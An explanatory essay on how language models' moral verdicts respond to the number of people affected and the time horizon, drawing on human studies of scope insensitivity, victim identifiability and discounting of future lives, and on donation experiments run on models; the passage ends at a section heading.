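# How language models' moral verdicts change with the number of people affected and the time horizon

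## What it means for a moral verdict to depend on scale

People ask language models moral questions, such as which charity does more good, which patient should go first, or whether a policy is fair. Many of these questions include quantities, such as how many people a decision affects or how far into the future its effects reach. Changing either quantity may or may not change the model's answer. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people's moral judgments depend on these quantities, and researchers who test models have borrowed many of their methods.

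Suppose three villages with 10, 1,000 and 100,000 inhabitants face the same food shortage, and feeding one person costs the same in each. A relief fund's staff ask a model how much money each village should get. The model might recommend $100, $10,000 and $1 million, which is $10 per inhabitant. It might recommend $100, $300 and $500, so that the largest village gets the most in total but by far the least per inhabitant. It might also recommend $100 for each village, or less for the largest village than for either of the others.

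Each recommendation is a verdict, meaning a model's stated judgment of what is right, better or more deserving. A verdict can be a choice, a rating or, as here, an allocation. Scope sensitivity is how much a verdict changes when the number affected or the size of the effect changes. Researchers call it scope insensitivity when the number changes greatly and the verdict changes little or not at all. *Scope Insensitivity* (Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues, 2015) applies the term to people's weak response to the number of lives at risk in large humanitarian disasters.

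### Response curves

With enough villages of different sizes, a researcher can plot the recommended sum against the number of people. The table gives five possible curves, all starting from $10 for one person.

| People in need | Proportional | Logarithmic | Threshold (at 50 people) | Flat | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10.00 |
| 10 | $100 | $20 | $10 | $10 | $3.16 |
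| 100 | $1,000 | $30 | $40 | $10 | $1.00 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $40 | $40 | $10 | $0.32 |

Dickert and colleagues write the proportional curve as R = X × N, where R is the response, X is the response to one victim and N is the number of victims. The formula assumes that helping one more person always costs the same, but often it doesn't. A well, for example, costs much the same whether 50 or 100 people drink from it. A model that recommends less than proportional funding may therefore be accounting for costs correctly, so a researcher who wants to know how it values lives has to fix the costs in the prompt.

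On the logarithmic curve, every tenfold rise adds the same amount, here $10, so the nine extra people between 1 and 10 add a little over a dollar each, while the 900 between 100 and 1,000 add about a cent each. The shape comes from the study of perception. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) recounts that Gustav Fechner proposed a logarithmic law in the nineteenth century for how sensation grows with a stimulus such as light or weight, and that S. S. Stevens later found that a power function fitted the measurements better. Dickert and colleagues use the power form for lives, R = X × N^b with b between 0 and 1, and call the pattern psychophysical numbing.

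The power function and the logarithm give similar values over a short range but diverge over a long one. With b at 0.5, the power function gives about $316 for 1,000 people and $10,000 for a million, while the logarithm gives $40 and $70. The two will be hard to tell apart in an experiment that stops at ten victims.

A threshold curve stays level until the number of people affected passes some point, then jumps. Organisations sometimes consider adopting such a rule. Dickert and colleagues, for example, mention a policy under which a set number of lives at risk would automatically trigger action. They also describe a more gradual curve that rises proportionally at first, then more steeply once losses threaten the survival of the whole group.

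A curve may be flat because the respondent paid no attention to the number, or because the respondent holds a principle that numbers should not decide the matter. The philosopher John Taurek took the second view, arguing that each person should get the same chance of rescue regardless of group size.

The falling curve follows R = X × N^−b, and the table again uses b = 0.5. Slovic proposed this kind of function to describe what he calls the collapse of compassion. Compassion fade is the broader term for a fall in concern or giving as the number of victims rises. Compassion fade is easily confused with diminishing sensitivity, because the sum per person also shrinks on the logarithmic and flat curves. The total shrinks only on the falling curve, where a village would get more help if fewer of its people were hungry.

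### Three ways to widen who is affected

The villages above differ only in their number of people. A prompt can also extend who is affected to other kinds of beings, or to people who do not exist yet, and a model's verdict may change with one of these differences but not another.

Adding more people of the same kind changes only N. Adding strangers or animals also raises the question of how much each one counts, so in the notation of Dickert and colleagues, X is in doubt as well as N. For example, the fund might compare a foreign village with one in its own country, or the villagers with their cattle. The weight a model gives each group could be exactly proportional to the group's size, and the model could still count a member of one group as worth a tenth of a member of the other.

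Some experiments vary how close the affected people are without changing how many there are. *Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) reports ten donation experiments on 16 language models. In one of them, the victims lived in the United States, Eastern Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, while their age and the severity of their situation stayed the same. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes rewordings of a dilemma that change how socially close the affected people are.

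People not yet born are human like the villagers, but they do not exist yet when the fund decides, and the decision may influence which of them are ever born. A well dug this year will serve children whose parents have not met. A model could give those children full weight, less weight, or no weight.

Ordinary sentences often combine several aspects of scale. A prompt saying that a dam will help a valley for two hundred years increases the number of people affected, includes people not yet born, and puts most of the benefit far in the future. If the verdict changes, we can't tell from that change alone which of the three caused it.

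### Three things called a time horizon

"Time horizon" can mean the delay before a benefit arrives, a deadline after which results no longer count, or the number of generations an evaluator considers. Lengthening one can have the opposite effect on a verdict from lengthening another.

A longer time horizon can mean a longer wait for a benefit or a later date for judging results, and the two can have opposite effects on a moral verdict. Suppose the fund can feed 100 people this month or dig an irrigation channel that will feed 300 people in five years. If the channel will take fifteen years instead, the case for it is weaker. If it still takes five years but the fund's trustees agree to judge results after ten years instead of one, the case is stronger, because the 300 people are now counted. A headline that a model "favours the short term over longer horizons" could describe a reaction to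 either change.

The effect of delay is usually measured by the discount rate, which is how fast the value given to an outcome falls as the outcome gets further in the future. At 5% a year, feeding 300 people in five years is worth about as much as feeding 235 today. Someone might discount the later outcome because, for example, the channel might never be finished, or the villagers might be richer by then and need the food less. Pure time preference means giving an outcome less weight only because it comes later. The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence on models, much of which concerns delayed money. A dollar today can earn interest, which is an ordinary reason to want it sooner, but that reason does not obviously apply to saving a life.

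The number of generations considered determines whose lives enter the calculation. A span of ten generations extends beyond the villagers' children to people living some 250 years from now, but they may still carry little weight. At the same discount rate of 5% a year, a life saved 250 years from now would count for about five millionths of a life saved today, so a model's answer could mention distant descendants even if its verdict depended almost entirely on the effects on people alive today.

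### Judging one case or several

The same respondent can produce different curves depending on which other cases they see at the same time. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes separate evaluation, in which someone judges each case alone, from joint evaluation, in which they judge two or more side by side.

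Hsee and colleagues review a study in which participants said what salary they would pay a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in a specialised language and had a grade average of 3.0 on a five-point scale; the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one ($33,200 against $31,200). Among participants who saw only one candidate, the one with better grades received higher offers ($32,700 against $26,800). Hsee and colleagues explain the reversal by how easily people can evaluate each attribute on its own. A grade average of 4.9 out of 5 is plainly good, but it is hard to tell whether 70 programs is a lot without another candidate's total for comparison.

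A count of people in need, like the count of programs, is often hard to judge on its own. Hsee and colleagues derive the shape of a separate judgment from what the judge knows about the scale, and their account applies readily to the relief fund. An evaluator who reads "1,000 people" without knowing how large such shortages usually are will tend to respond much the same way to any number, which produces a flat curve. One who knows that a typical appeal concerns 500 people will tend to treat anything below that as small and anything above it as large, which produces a step, though in practice the step softens into an S. One who knows that appeals range from 10 people to 100,000 can place each village along that range, so the curve rises throughout. All three evaluators might care about numbers equally, so a flat curve from separate evaluation is fairly weak evidence of indifference.

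The reversal also occurs in charitable giving. Slovic reports experiments by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people gave far more to a single sick child than to a group of eight when each person saw only the child or only the group. When people were instead asked to choose between one of those children and the remaining seven, 69% chose the seven.

Sequential evaluation falls between separate and joint evaluation. The judge sees the cases one at a time until they have seen them all. People remember earlier cases, so their later judgments become partly comparative. Researchers have more control with a model. Presenting each village in a new conversation, with no stored memory, keeps the evaluations separate, while listing the villages in one prompt produces a joint evaluation.

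### What the researcher asks for

The form of the answer also matters, however many cases are in view. In a rating or allocation task, the model gives a number for each case. Raiyan asked models to allocate between $0 and $5, in whole dollars, and in one experiment varied the number of victims from 1 to 3,000,000. Allocations on that scale cannot grow in proportion to the number of victims. A model that gives $5 to one victim cannot give more to a thousand, and two of the 16 models gave the full $5 on average both to an individually described victim and to a large group described by statistics. Such scales can still show whether the verdict rises, stays level or falls.

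A paired choice, in which the model picks one of two outcomes, removes the ceiling but only ranks the outcomes. A model that prefers helping 1,000 people to helping 10 could have a proportional, a logarithmic or a threshold curve. To find out which, researchers trade off the number of people against something else, such as the severity of the harm or a sum of money, and look for the point where the model's choice switches. That point gives an exchange rate, the number of units of one outcome that the model treats as equal to one unit of another, judging by its choices. In a matching task, the respondent gives the rate directly by filling in a missing figure so that the two options are equally good.

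These methods can give different results. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people compared two killings, the more gruesome of which saved more lives. Participants favoured the more gruesome killing much more often in matching tasks than when choosing or rating.

Sacrificial dilemmas add a complication because the model must say whether to harm some people to save others. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varied the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed from 1:10 to 10:1 and recorded how often each model chose to act. When the dilemmas were presented as text, most models produced an S-shaped curve, including LLaMA-3.2-90B, whose probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. A model that refused at every ratio would produce a flat line, but its refusals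 might reflect a rule against killing rather than indifference to how many people live.

### Why one model gives several answers

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that the model thereby learns to simulate many characters, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the assistant that users meet. Part of that later training is instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests and give answers that people approve of. A reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI trains its reasoning models to do this through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

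A model's verdicts can change between stages of training. Raiyan compared two versions of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B. The base version, which was only pre-trained, gave an average of $3.11 to a described victim and $2.25 to a statistical group. The instruction-tuned version gave $5.00 and $4.01. Raiyan treats such gaps as suggestive, since the versions may differ in more than instruction tuning.

Even a single version of a model can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When it is near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable word. At higher values, the answers can vary.

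Models' verdicts also change with a prompt's wording and context. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) found that adding morally irrelevant text shifted the probability of a verdict by 5.85% to 48.49% on average in one set of tests. In the dilemma experiment with varying ratios, the curves often flattened when the models received the scene as an image. To allow for some of this variation, Raiyan wrote each core prompt in three equivalent wordings and ran each condition three times at a temperature of zero and ten times at 0.7. A model's reported verdict in such an experiment is an average over many answers, some of which may disagree.

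## How people's judgments respond to numbers and to time

Much of the evidence on how people respond to numbers comes from surveys about the environment. Governments sometimes need a money value for things that nobody buys or sells, such as a clean coast or a living forest. In a contingent valuation survey, economists describe a programme that would protect something of this kind and ask people how much they would pay for the programme. People who value what it protects should be willing to pay more to protect more of it, and a scope test checks whether they are.

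### Birds, lakes and forests

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected officials to put a price on the damage with a contingent valuation survey, so it hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine whether the method gives valid answers. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes what became the most famous scope test. Visitors to two shopping malls filled in a questionnaire about migratory waterfowl that die in waste-oil ponds. Each visitor received one of three versions, in which covering the ponds would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

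On average, people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The median was $25 in all three groups. In the power function R = X × N^b, a rise from $80 to $88 over a hundredfold increase in the number of birds gives a b of about 0.02, so the curve is almost flat. None of the tests comparing the three distributions found a significant difference.

The data were noisy, though. Desvousges and colleagues excluded 29% of the 1,205 questionnaires, mostly because the visitor had not given a number or had refused in protest to pay anything. Standard deviations among the remaining 855 ranged from $132 to $187. They calculated that their samples would have to at least double for differences of the size they saw to be significant. A larger sample might have shown that people would pay more for 200,000 birds, but the extra sum would still have been small.

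Richard Carson, an economist who had helped to develop the method, criticises the bird study in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). He objects that people filled in the forms by themselves in a mall, that many of them were young, and that a few very large answers distorted the averages. The questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who judged by the percentage saw three small amounts. When Carson reanalysed the data with the most extreme answers trimmed, people offered about $8.50 more for each extra percentage point of the population saved. The trimmed averages still didn't rise steadily with the number of birds, and Carson accepts that the study probably counts as evidence of insensitivity.

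Carson mainly argues that the bird study is unusual. He lists more than 30 surveys in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and their valuations differed significantly. The subjects include farmland in Canada, deaths in car accidents and marine debris on distant beaches. He attributes most failures to find a difference to surveys that people misunderstood or did not believe. In a study of Kentucky horse farms, for example, people valued preserving all the farms less than preserving 75% of them, probably because they doubted that anyone could preserve them all, which would mean they were still paying attention to the number.

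Later counts are less favourable to the method. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, cites a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues in which 27 of 59 studies of non-use values (what people would pay for things they will never use themselves) failed a scope test that used separate groups. Among studies of forests, 7 of 11 failed. In this literature, well-designed surveys often show scope sensitivity, but nearly half of surveys do not.

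A survey can also pass the scope test with a very small response. In 1993 an expert panel convened by NOAA, the US government's ocean agency, listed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope among the faults that make a survey unreliable, according to *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016). Economists still disagree about what counts as adequate. *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) points out that the standard test checks only whether a difference is statistically significant, and reports finding just three studies that made it possible to judge whether the difference was large enough. Chapman and colleagues, whose own survey was particularly criticized, reply that the critics misinterpreted it. *Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) treats the size of the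 response as a question of economic significance, separate from statistical significance.

In the 1980s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reported that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all the lakes of Ontario than in one small area of the province. Carson read the values off Kahneman's graph and found that the sum for the whole province was 50% higher. Whether that counts as responding to the number of lakes depends on the standard, because a 50% difference is easy to detect in a survey but much smaller than the difference in the number of lakes.

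Chung's own preregistered experiment gives one of the clearest recent measurements. Participants in London watched a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon rainforest, either on a tablet or through a virtual reality headset in a warm, humid room that smelled of wet soil. They then said what they would pay for programmes protecting 20% and 50% of the forest. The scope elasticity (b in the power function) was 0.588 with virtual reality and 0.576 with video, so people would pay about 1.7 times as much to protect 2.5 times as much forest. No group only read a text, so the experiment cannot show that the pictures increased sensitivity. Every participant also valued both programmes, which probably increased sensitivity.

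The unit used to report a number can change the curve. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) mentions an experiment in which people judged the size of wars by their death tolls. The exponent was 0.32 when they read the total deaths per war and 0.99, or almost proportional, when they read the same losses as deaths per day. The table converts these exponents into the effect of doubling the number.

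| Experiment | What varied | Exponent b | Effect of doubling the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desvousges and colleagues | Birds saved; each person saw one number | 0.02 | 1% more |
| War deaths, reported by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | Deaths per war | 0.32 | 25% more |
| Chung | Share of the Amazon protected; each person saw both | 0.58 | About 50% more |
| War deaths, reported by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues | Deaths per day | 0.99 | 99% more |

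The rows measure different things, such as how large people judge a war to have been and how much they would pay to prevent one. Even so, they make it hard to identify a single human exponent to compare with a model's.

### The same number of lives from a larger total

In the bird study, people's answers barely changed with the number of birds saved. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues instead kept the number of lives saved fixed and varied how many people were at risk, which they thought should not affect the value of saving those lives.

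In their first study, 54 students imagined being officials of a small country with several programmes to consider. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each water programme with a transport programme and a jobs programme, rather than with each other, on a scale from −6 to +6 where positive scores meant a preference for the water programme. The programme for the small camp averaged 0.45 and the one for the large camp −0.20. When asked directly where it was better to save the 4,500 lives, 44% chose the small camp, 14% chose the large one and 42% had no preference.

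The second study produced a much larger gap. Another 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. The plane would increase the share of a camp's water needs being met by 45 percentage points in a small camp, for instance from 5% to 50%, and by 2 points in a large one. The students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and they would send the plane 93% of the time to a small camp but only 59% of the time to a large one. These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought the plane would save substantially more lives in a small camp, since that belief gave them a good reason to prefer the small camp.

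In the third study, 165 students played the head of a charity with $10 million to give to a medical institution. They stated the minimum number of lives a treatment would have to save to deserve the money. The diseases killed 15,000, 160,000 or 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students set a higher minimum for diseases that killed more people, with medians of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of 100. The large gap between the two groups' minimums suggests that many students had little idea what number was reasonable and based their answers on the death toll.

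Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the first two studies in five rounds of data collection with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The plane study replicated both times. The study with the transport and jobs programmes gave the opposite result to the original all three times, with people preferring to save 4,500 lives in the larger camp.

Ziano and colleagues discuss several possible reasons, including how people compared the options and their views about helping their own country first. The wording may matter too. Students in the plane study read what percentage of each camp's need the plane would meet, and a percentage is easy to judge on its own because people know it runs from 0 to 100. The programmer's grade average in the hiring study by Hsee and colleagues is easy to judge for a similar reason. A camp's population is harder to judge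 on its own, like the number of programs a programmer has written. On this reading, people respond strongly to proportions when a question states them, and less predictably when they have to work them out.

### One victim or several

Research on charitable giving often compares donations for one child with donations for many. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic let people donate part of the $5 they had just earned for completing a survey. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

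This comparison changes two things at once, because Rokia is one person and has a name and a story. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) separate identifiability, which is whether people know who the victim is, from singularity, which is whether there is one victim or a group. Only singularity concerns numbers, so the identifiable victim effect could be real even if people responded perfectly to numbers whenever all the victims were equally anonymous.

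Västfjäll and colleagues (2014) came closer to isolating the effect of the number of victims. According to the account of their study in *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026), people who read about Rokia gave more than people who read about both Rokia and a boy called Moussa. Both children were named, so the drop is compassion fade. It starts at the second victim, well before people might lose track of how many there are.

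In one experiment, Kogut and Ritov (2005) had people read about either one or eight sick children who needed an expensive treatment, with or without identifying details. A single identified child attracted 47% more money than a single unidentified child and 77% more than eight identified children. Without identifying details, the eight children attracted 26% more than the single child. This suggests that a single victim attracts more money than a group only when people know who the victim is. But each of the four conditions had at most about 30 participants, and in most of them the standard deviation was larger than the average contribution.

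Majumder and colleagues repeated that experiment with a much larger sample. They recruited 2,003 Americans online, of whom 930 ended up in the four original conditions. The four averages fell within 6% of one another, and neither the number of children nor the identifying details made a significant difference. The sample was large enough to detect an effect far weaker than the original one. In added conditions, participants offered more to children from their own group than to outsiders, so they weren't indifferent to what they read.

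In the replication, eight children received about as much as one. This result counts against compassion fade, which predicts that giving falls as the number of people in need rises. But it is no evidence that people respond well to numbers, because giving barely changed when there were eight times as many children.

Estimates of the identifiable victim effect have also shrunk in the wider literature. Lee and Feeley (2016) combined 41 effects from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05, which means that the average gift to an identified victim exceeded the average gift to an unidentified one by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The three most statistically powerful studies found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. Maier and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of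 journals to print positive results. They estimated a correlation of 0.002, and the data were about 15 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. They also tried and failed to reproduce the finding of Small, Loewenstein and Slovic in a new experiment.

Majumder and colleagues list other recent results, some of which contradict compassion fade. In a 2023 study by Gilad Feldman and others, people donated larger proportions when more children were affected. Moche and colleagues (2023) found that people gave more help to three adults than to one. A 2022 study by Moche and colleagues found only weak effects. The result in Israel was barely significant, and in Sweden an effect appeared in what people said they would give but not in what they gave.

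Stories may still raise more money than statistics in some settings. Lee-Robbins and Adar showed people videos about a humanitarian crisis and gave them the option to donate. The videos contained either charts, or photographs and stories of individuals, or both. Stories alone raised the most, and the mixture raised the least. In the original Rokia experiment, adding statistics to a story also reduced donations. But Lee-Robbins and Adar compared ways of presenting one crisis, so their experiment does not show how donations change with the number of victims.

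### Why comparison makes numbers count

A shopper who reads that a programme would save 2,000 birds has to decide whether that is a lot. Kahneman and others have argued that people picture a typical case, such as a single bird soaked in oil, and name a price based on how the picture makes them feel. The picture is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. When both numbers are on one page, people can tell the options apart only by the number. This is a second reason, besides the one Hsee and colleagues give, why answers that barely change with the number in separate evaluation need not mean that people are indifferent to it.

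Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found evidence for this in the second part of their charity study. The same 165 students now saw the three treatments side by side. One would cut deaths from 15,000 to 5,000, another from 160,000 to 145,000 and another from 290,000 to 270,000. Only about 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of lives saved, and the largest group ranked them by the number saved. Earlier, when each disease was on its own page, 65% had demanded that more lives be saved for diseases that killed more people. The side-by-side layout may not be the only reason for the difference, because this time the students also read how many lives each treatment would save and didn't have to supply a figure.

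Surveys that ask one person about several amounts of a good give similar results. According to Carson, they almost always find that people will pay more for a larger amount. Kahneman objected that these people may only be trying to look consistent. Someone who has just offered $20 for a small programme can see that offering $20 again for a large one would look foolish, and may raise the sum without thinking about how much larger the programme is.

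Carson answers with a survey about Mono Lake in California, which is known for its limestone towers. Respondents would pay a good deal for a first rise in the water level and more for a second, but much less for a third, which would topple many of the towers and displace some species. People following the rule that more is better would not have answered this way. The survey shows that respondents noticed what each level would do to the lake, but not that the sums they named were right.

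People don't always favour the larger number when they see the options together. Majumder and colleagues cite work by Arvid Erlandsson (2021) that did not find a clear preference for saving more people across all the ways of asking, which included joint evaluation and forced choice. It is also unclear whether joint or separate evaluation better measures what people value. In joint evaluation, people don't have to judge a number in isolation, but they can also tell that the researcher is interested in the number. Appeals for donations usually arrive one at a time, so separate evaluation may predict giving better, even if people would reject their own judgments after seeing them side by side.

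### Lives saved later

Economists have also asked people to trade lives saved now against lives saved later, which avoids the complication that money can earn interest. Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney surveyed about 3,000 households for *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994). For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

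These exchange rates correspond to discount rates of about 7% a year over 25 years and about 4% a year over a century, so no single constant rate fits the answers. At a constant 7%, it would take several hundred lives in 100 years to match one today, rather than 45. People in this survey gave future lives much less weight than present ones, but the weight fell more slowly as the delay grew.

These rates may reflect more than pure time preference, because people might also doubt that a programme would still be running after 50 years, or expect medicine to have found another way to save the same people by then.

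In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), Shane Frederick compared several ways of asking people about present and future lives. The implied discount rate varied greatly with the framing, which means that a rate measured with one format partly reflects that format. Many formats gave no evidence that people value future lives less than present ones. Some did produce discounting, so the results don't prove that people are impartial between generations.

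More recent evidence comes from *Policy Discounting Across and Beyond the Lifespan*, which reports a British survey of 2,405 adults carried out in April 2023. Each person chose eight times between two government policies that would save lives. The government would pay at once, but the benefits would come later. Each policy would cost between £10 million and £500 million and save between 500 and 100,000 lives. For about half of the respondents, the delay was 10, 30, 50, 65 or 100 years. The rest read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

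People preferred earlier benefits. Among those without children, the chance of choosing a policy was about 57% if its benefits came within their lifetime, 49% if they came shortly afterwards and 41% if they came long afterwards. The figures for parents were 59%, 50% and 43%. Support fell by about the same amount at each step, whereas it should have dropped sharply at the end of people's own lives and then levelled off if they mainly wanted benefits that they would live to see. Parents, whose children might still benefit, responded much like people without children.

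These percentages are averages over policies that also differed in cost and in lives saved, so they don't show how many future lives people consider equal to one present life. The survey also didn't separate the effect of delay from doubt about whether the benefits would arrive. It does confirm, in a large sample, that people tend to choose earlier benefits when a question about saving lives states the delay.

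### Extinction and the size of the population

Human extinction combines an extreme number of deaths with the longest possible time horizon. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would prevent all the generations that might have followed.

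In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that left some survivors to rebuild. Participants thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction, but most did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. More of them did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, or when the victims were an animal species. Extinction also seemed uniquely bad to participants if it meant losing a very good future.

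Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the deaths and suffering the catastrophe itself causes. By that measure, Parfit's order looks wrong, because going from no deaths to billions is a bigger change than going from billions to somewhat more. People may be responding to numbers here in a fairly ordinary way while leaving out everyone not yet alive. Discounting future people would be different, because it would mean thinking of them and giving them less weight.

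Participants do count future people when a question makes them explicit. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants, on how people compare whole populations. Participants thought it good to create new happy people and bad to create new unhappy ones. They also weighed suffering more heavily than happiness, judging a population good overall only if it had more happy people than unhappy ones.

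Participants preferred populations with more total welfare, but they also preferred higher average welfare, and the two can conflict. If 1,000 people each have a welfare of −100, where anything below zero means a life of suffering, adding another 1,000 people at −50 raises the average to −75 but lowers the total from −100,000 to −150,000. In cases like this, participants judged it better to add the suffering people. The average doesn't depend on the number of people, and judging by it here led participants to favour more suffering.

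When Caviola and colleagues prompted participants to reflect, the preference for the greater total became stronger. Schubert and colleagues saw a similar shift when they asked people to think about the long term. People may value totals on reflection but overlook them when they answer quickly. Some of the shift may also come from the prompts themselves, because asking people to think again, or to consider the distant future, hints that their first answer missed something. It is hard to know how much of the shift would remain if the prompt pointed the other way.

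### What is firm and what is disputed

Most of this work finds that people's responses usually grow much less than in proportion to the number affected, even in the studies economists cite in defence of their surveys. It also finds that people's answers depend heavily on how the researcher asks, especially on whether they see other cases and whether the question gives a proportion.

The well-known finding that people give less to several victims than to one has not held up well. Small early experiments showed this effect, but participants in large replications gave about the same to eight children as to one. A language model that gave less to eight would therefore resemble only the participants in the early experiments. Economists still disagree about how much responses to a good survey should vary with scope. The dispute about future lives is more basic, because Frederick's results leave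 open whether people give a life less weight just because it is saved later.

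## Donation and rating experiments on models

In large replications, people offered about as much to eight sick children as to one. Raiyan ran similar experiments on 16 language models in March and April 2026 and collected 51,955 usable answers. In most of the experiments, Raiyan told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole-dollar amount of it to Save the Children, as in the Rokia experiment. No money changed hands, so each answer is only a hypothetical amount, either what the model would give or its estimate of what a person in that position would give.

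### From one child to three million

The seventh of the ten experiments tests the effect of numbers most directly. Its prompts described 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 100,000 or 3,000,000 hungry children, and the average gift fell 28%, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million. This is a drop of about 14 cents for each tenfold increase in the number of children. In the power function R = X × N^b, it corresponds to a b of about −0.02. The bird survey by Desvousges and colleagues gave a b of +0.02, which makes its curve about equally flat but sloping upward.

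The number of children accounted for only 6% of the variation in the gifts (an R² of 0.06). It accounted for 33% with LLaMA 3 70B, but none with IBM's Granite 3.3 or Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Granite gave almost everyone $5 in another of the experiments, so its gifts may have stayed flat only because they were already at the $5 maximum. Qwen3 usually gave less than $5, so it could have given more or less.

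In the pooled curve, the total gift fell as the number of people affected grew, which is compassion fade. Raiyan calls this psychophysical numbing, but as Dickert and colleagues use that term, the response still rises with the number affected. The difference matters to a charity that relies on such a model, because the largest disaster gets the most money under numbing but the least under compassion fade.

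The prompts also gave the single child a name and an age ("A child named Amara, aged 6, in Mali") but described larger groups only by their size, so part of the fall could be an identifiable victim effect. That effect probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The mean gift over all six group sizes was about $2.86, so if each size had a similar number of answers, the four middle sizes averaged about $2.88. In that case, gifts must have kept falling after the prompts stopped naming a child.

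The ninth experiment also suggests that naming Amara did not raise the gift to her by much. It described a single sick child at six levels of detail. Adding an age to "a child" raised the average gift by 38 cents, but adding a sex, a name and a home town lowered it to $3.27, the lowest of the six averages. That description was one line long and much like Amara's. A full biography raised the average to $3.62.

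### What five dollars can do

Raiyan holds that a rational agent's gift should rise in proportion to the number of victims, or at least increase with it. That standard is hard to apply to a $5 budget, because $5 buys the same amount of food whether a crisis affects a hundred children or three million. A donor who thinks only about what this gift will achieve has no reason to give more in the larger crisis, and could give the same amount each time while caring equally about every child.

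A gift that shrinks as the number of people in need grows is harder to justify. In a large crisis, $5 would feed a few children for a short time, as it would in a smaller one. A donor might feel that the gift is pointless because, shared among three million children, it comes to about one six-thousandth of a cent each, although nobody would divide it that way. Students in the study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues may have reasoned like this donor when they preferred to send a water plane to the smaller camp, where it would meet a larger share of the need.

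In every experiment but the first, a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) told the model that it was a participant in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that has learned from its training text that people neglect mass suffering could follow this instruction by giving less to larger groups. Its answer would then be a prediction about people rather than a verdict on what is right. The prediction might also be inaccurate, because compassion fade has held up poorly in large samples of people.

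### One child or eight

In the eighth experiment, Raiyan asked models to help pay for medical treatment for either one child or eight. When the prompt gave no details about the children, one child received $3.33 on average and eight received $3.13. When it gave each child a biography, one child received $3.598 and eight received $3.594. With 8,275 answers, the experiment is unlikely to have missed a sizeable difference.

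The number of children may have had some influence on the second result, even though Raiyan calls it "perfect quantity neglect". The group prompt contained eight biographies, so it had eight times as many appealing details, such as Fatou's gap-toothed smile and Boubacar's infectious laugh. Those details raised the gift by 46 cents for the group and 26 cents for the single child. They may have offset a reluctance to give to groups that appears when the details are missing.

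The pattern looks more like the larger replication by Majumder and colleagues than like Kogut and Ritov's original result with people. As with the hungry children, the right answer depends on costs missing from the prompt. If treating eight children costs eight times as much as treating one, $5 buys the same amount of treatment in both cases.

The models also rated how upset and how sympathetic they felt. Raiyan estimates that distress accounts for about 27% of the effect of the details on giving, and sympathy for about 6%. But the answer format required the donation before the ratings, so the ratings could not have influenced the donation unless a model worked them out before it began its answer. The models may instead have given ratings consistent with the amount they had already written.

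### Rokia and the fund for millions

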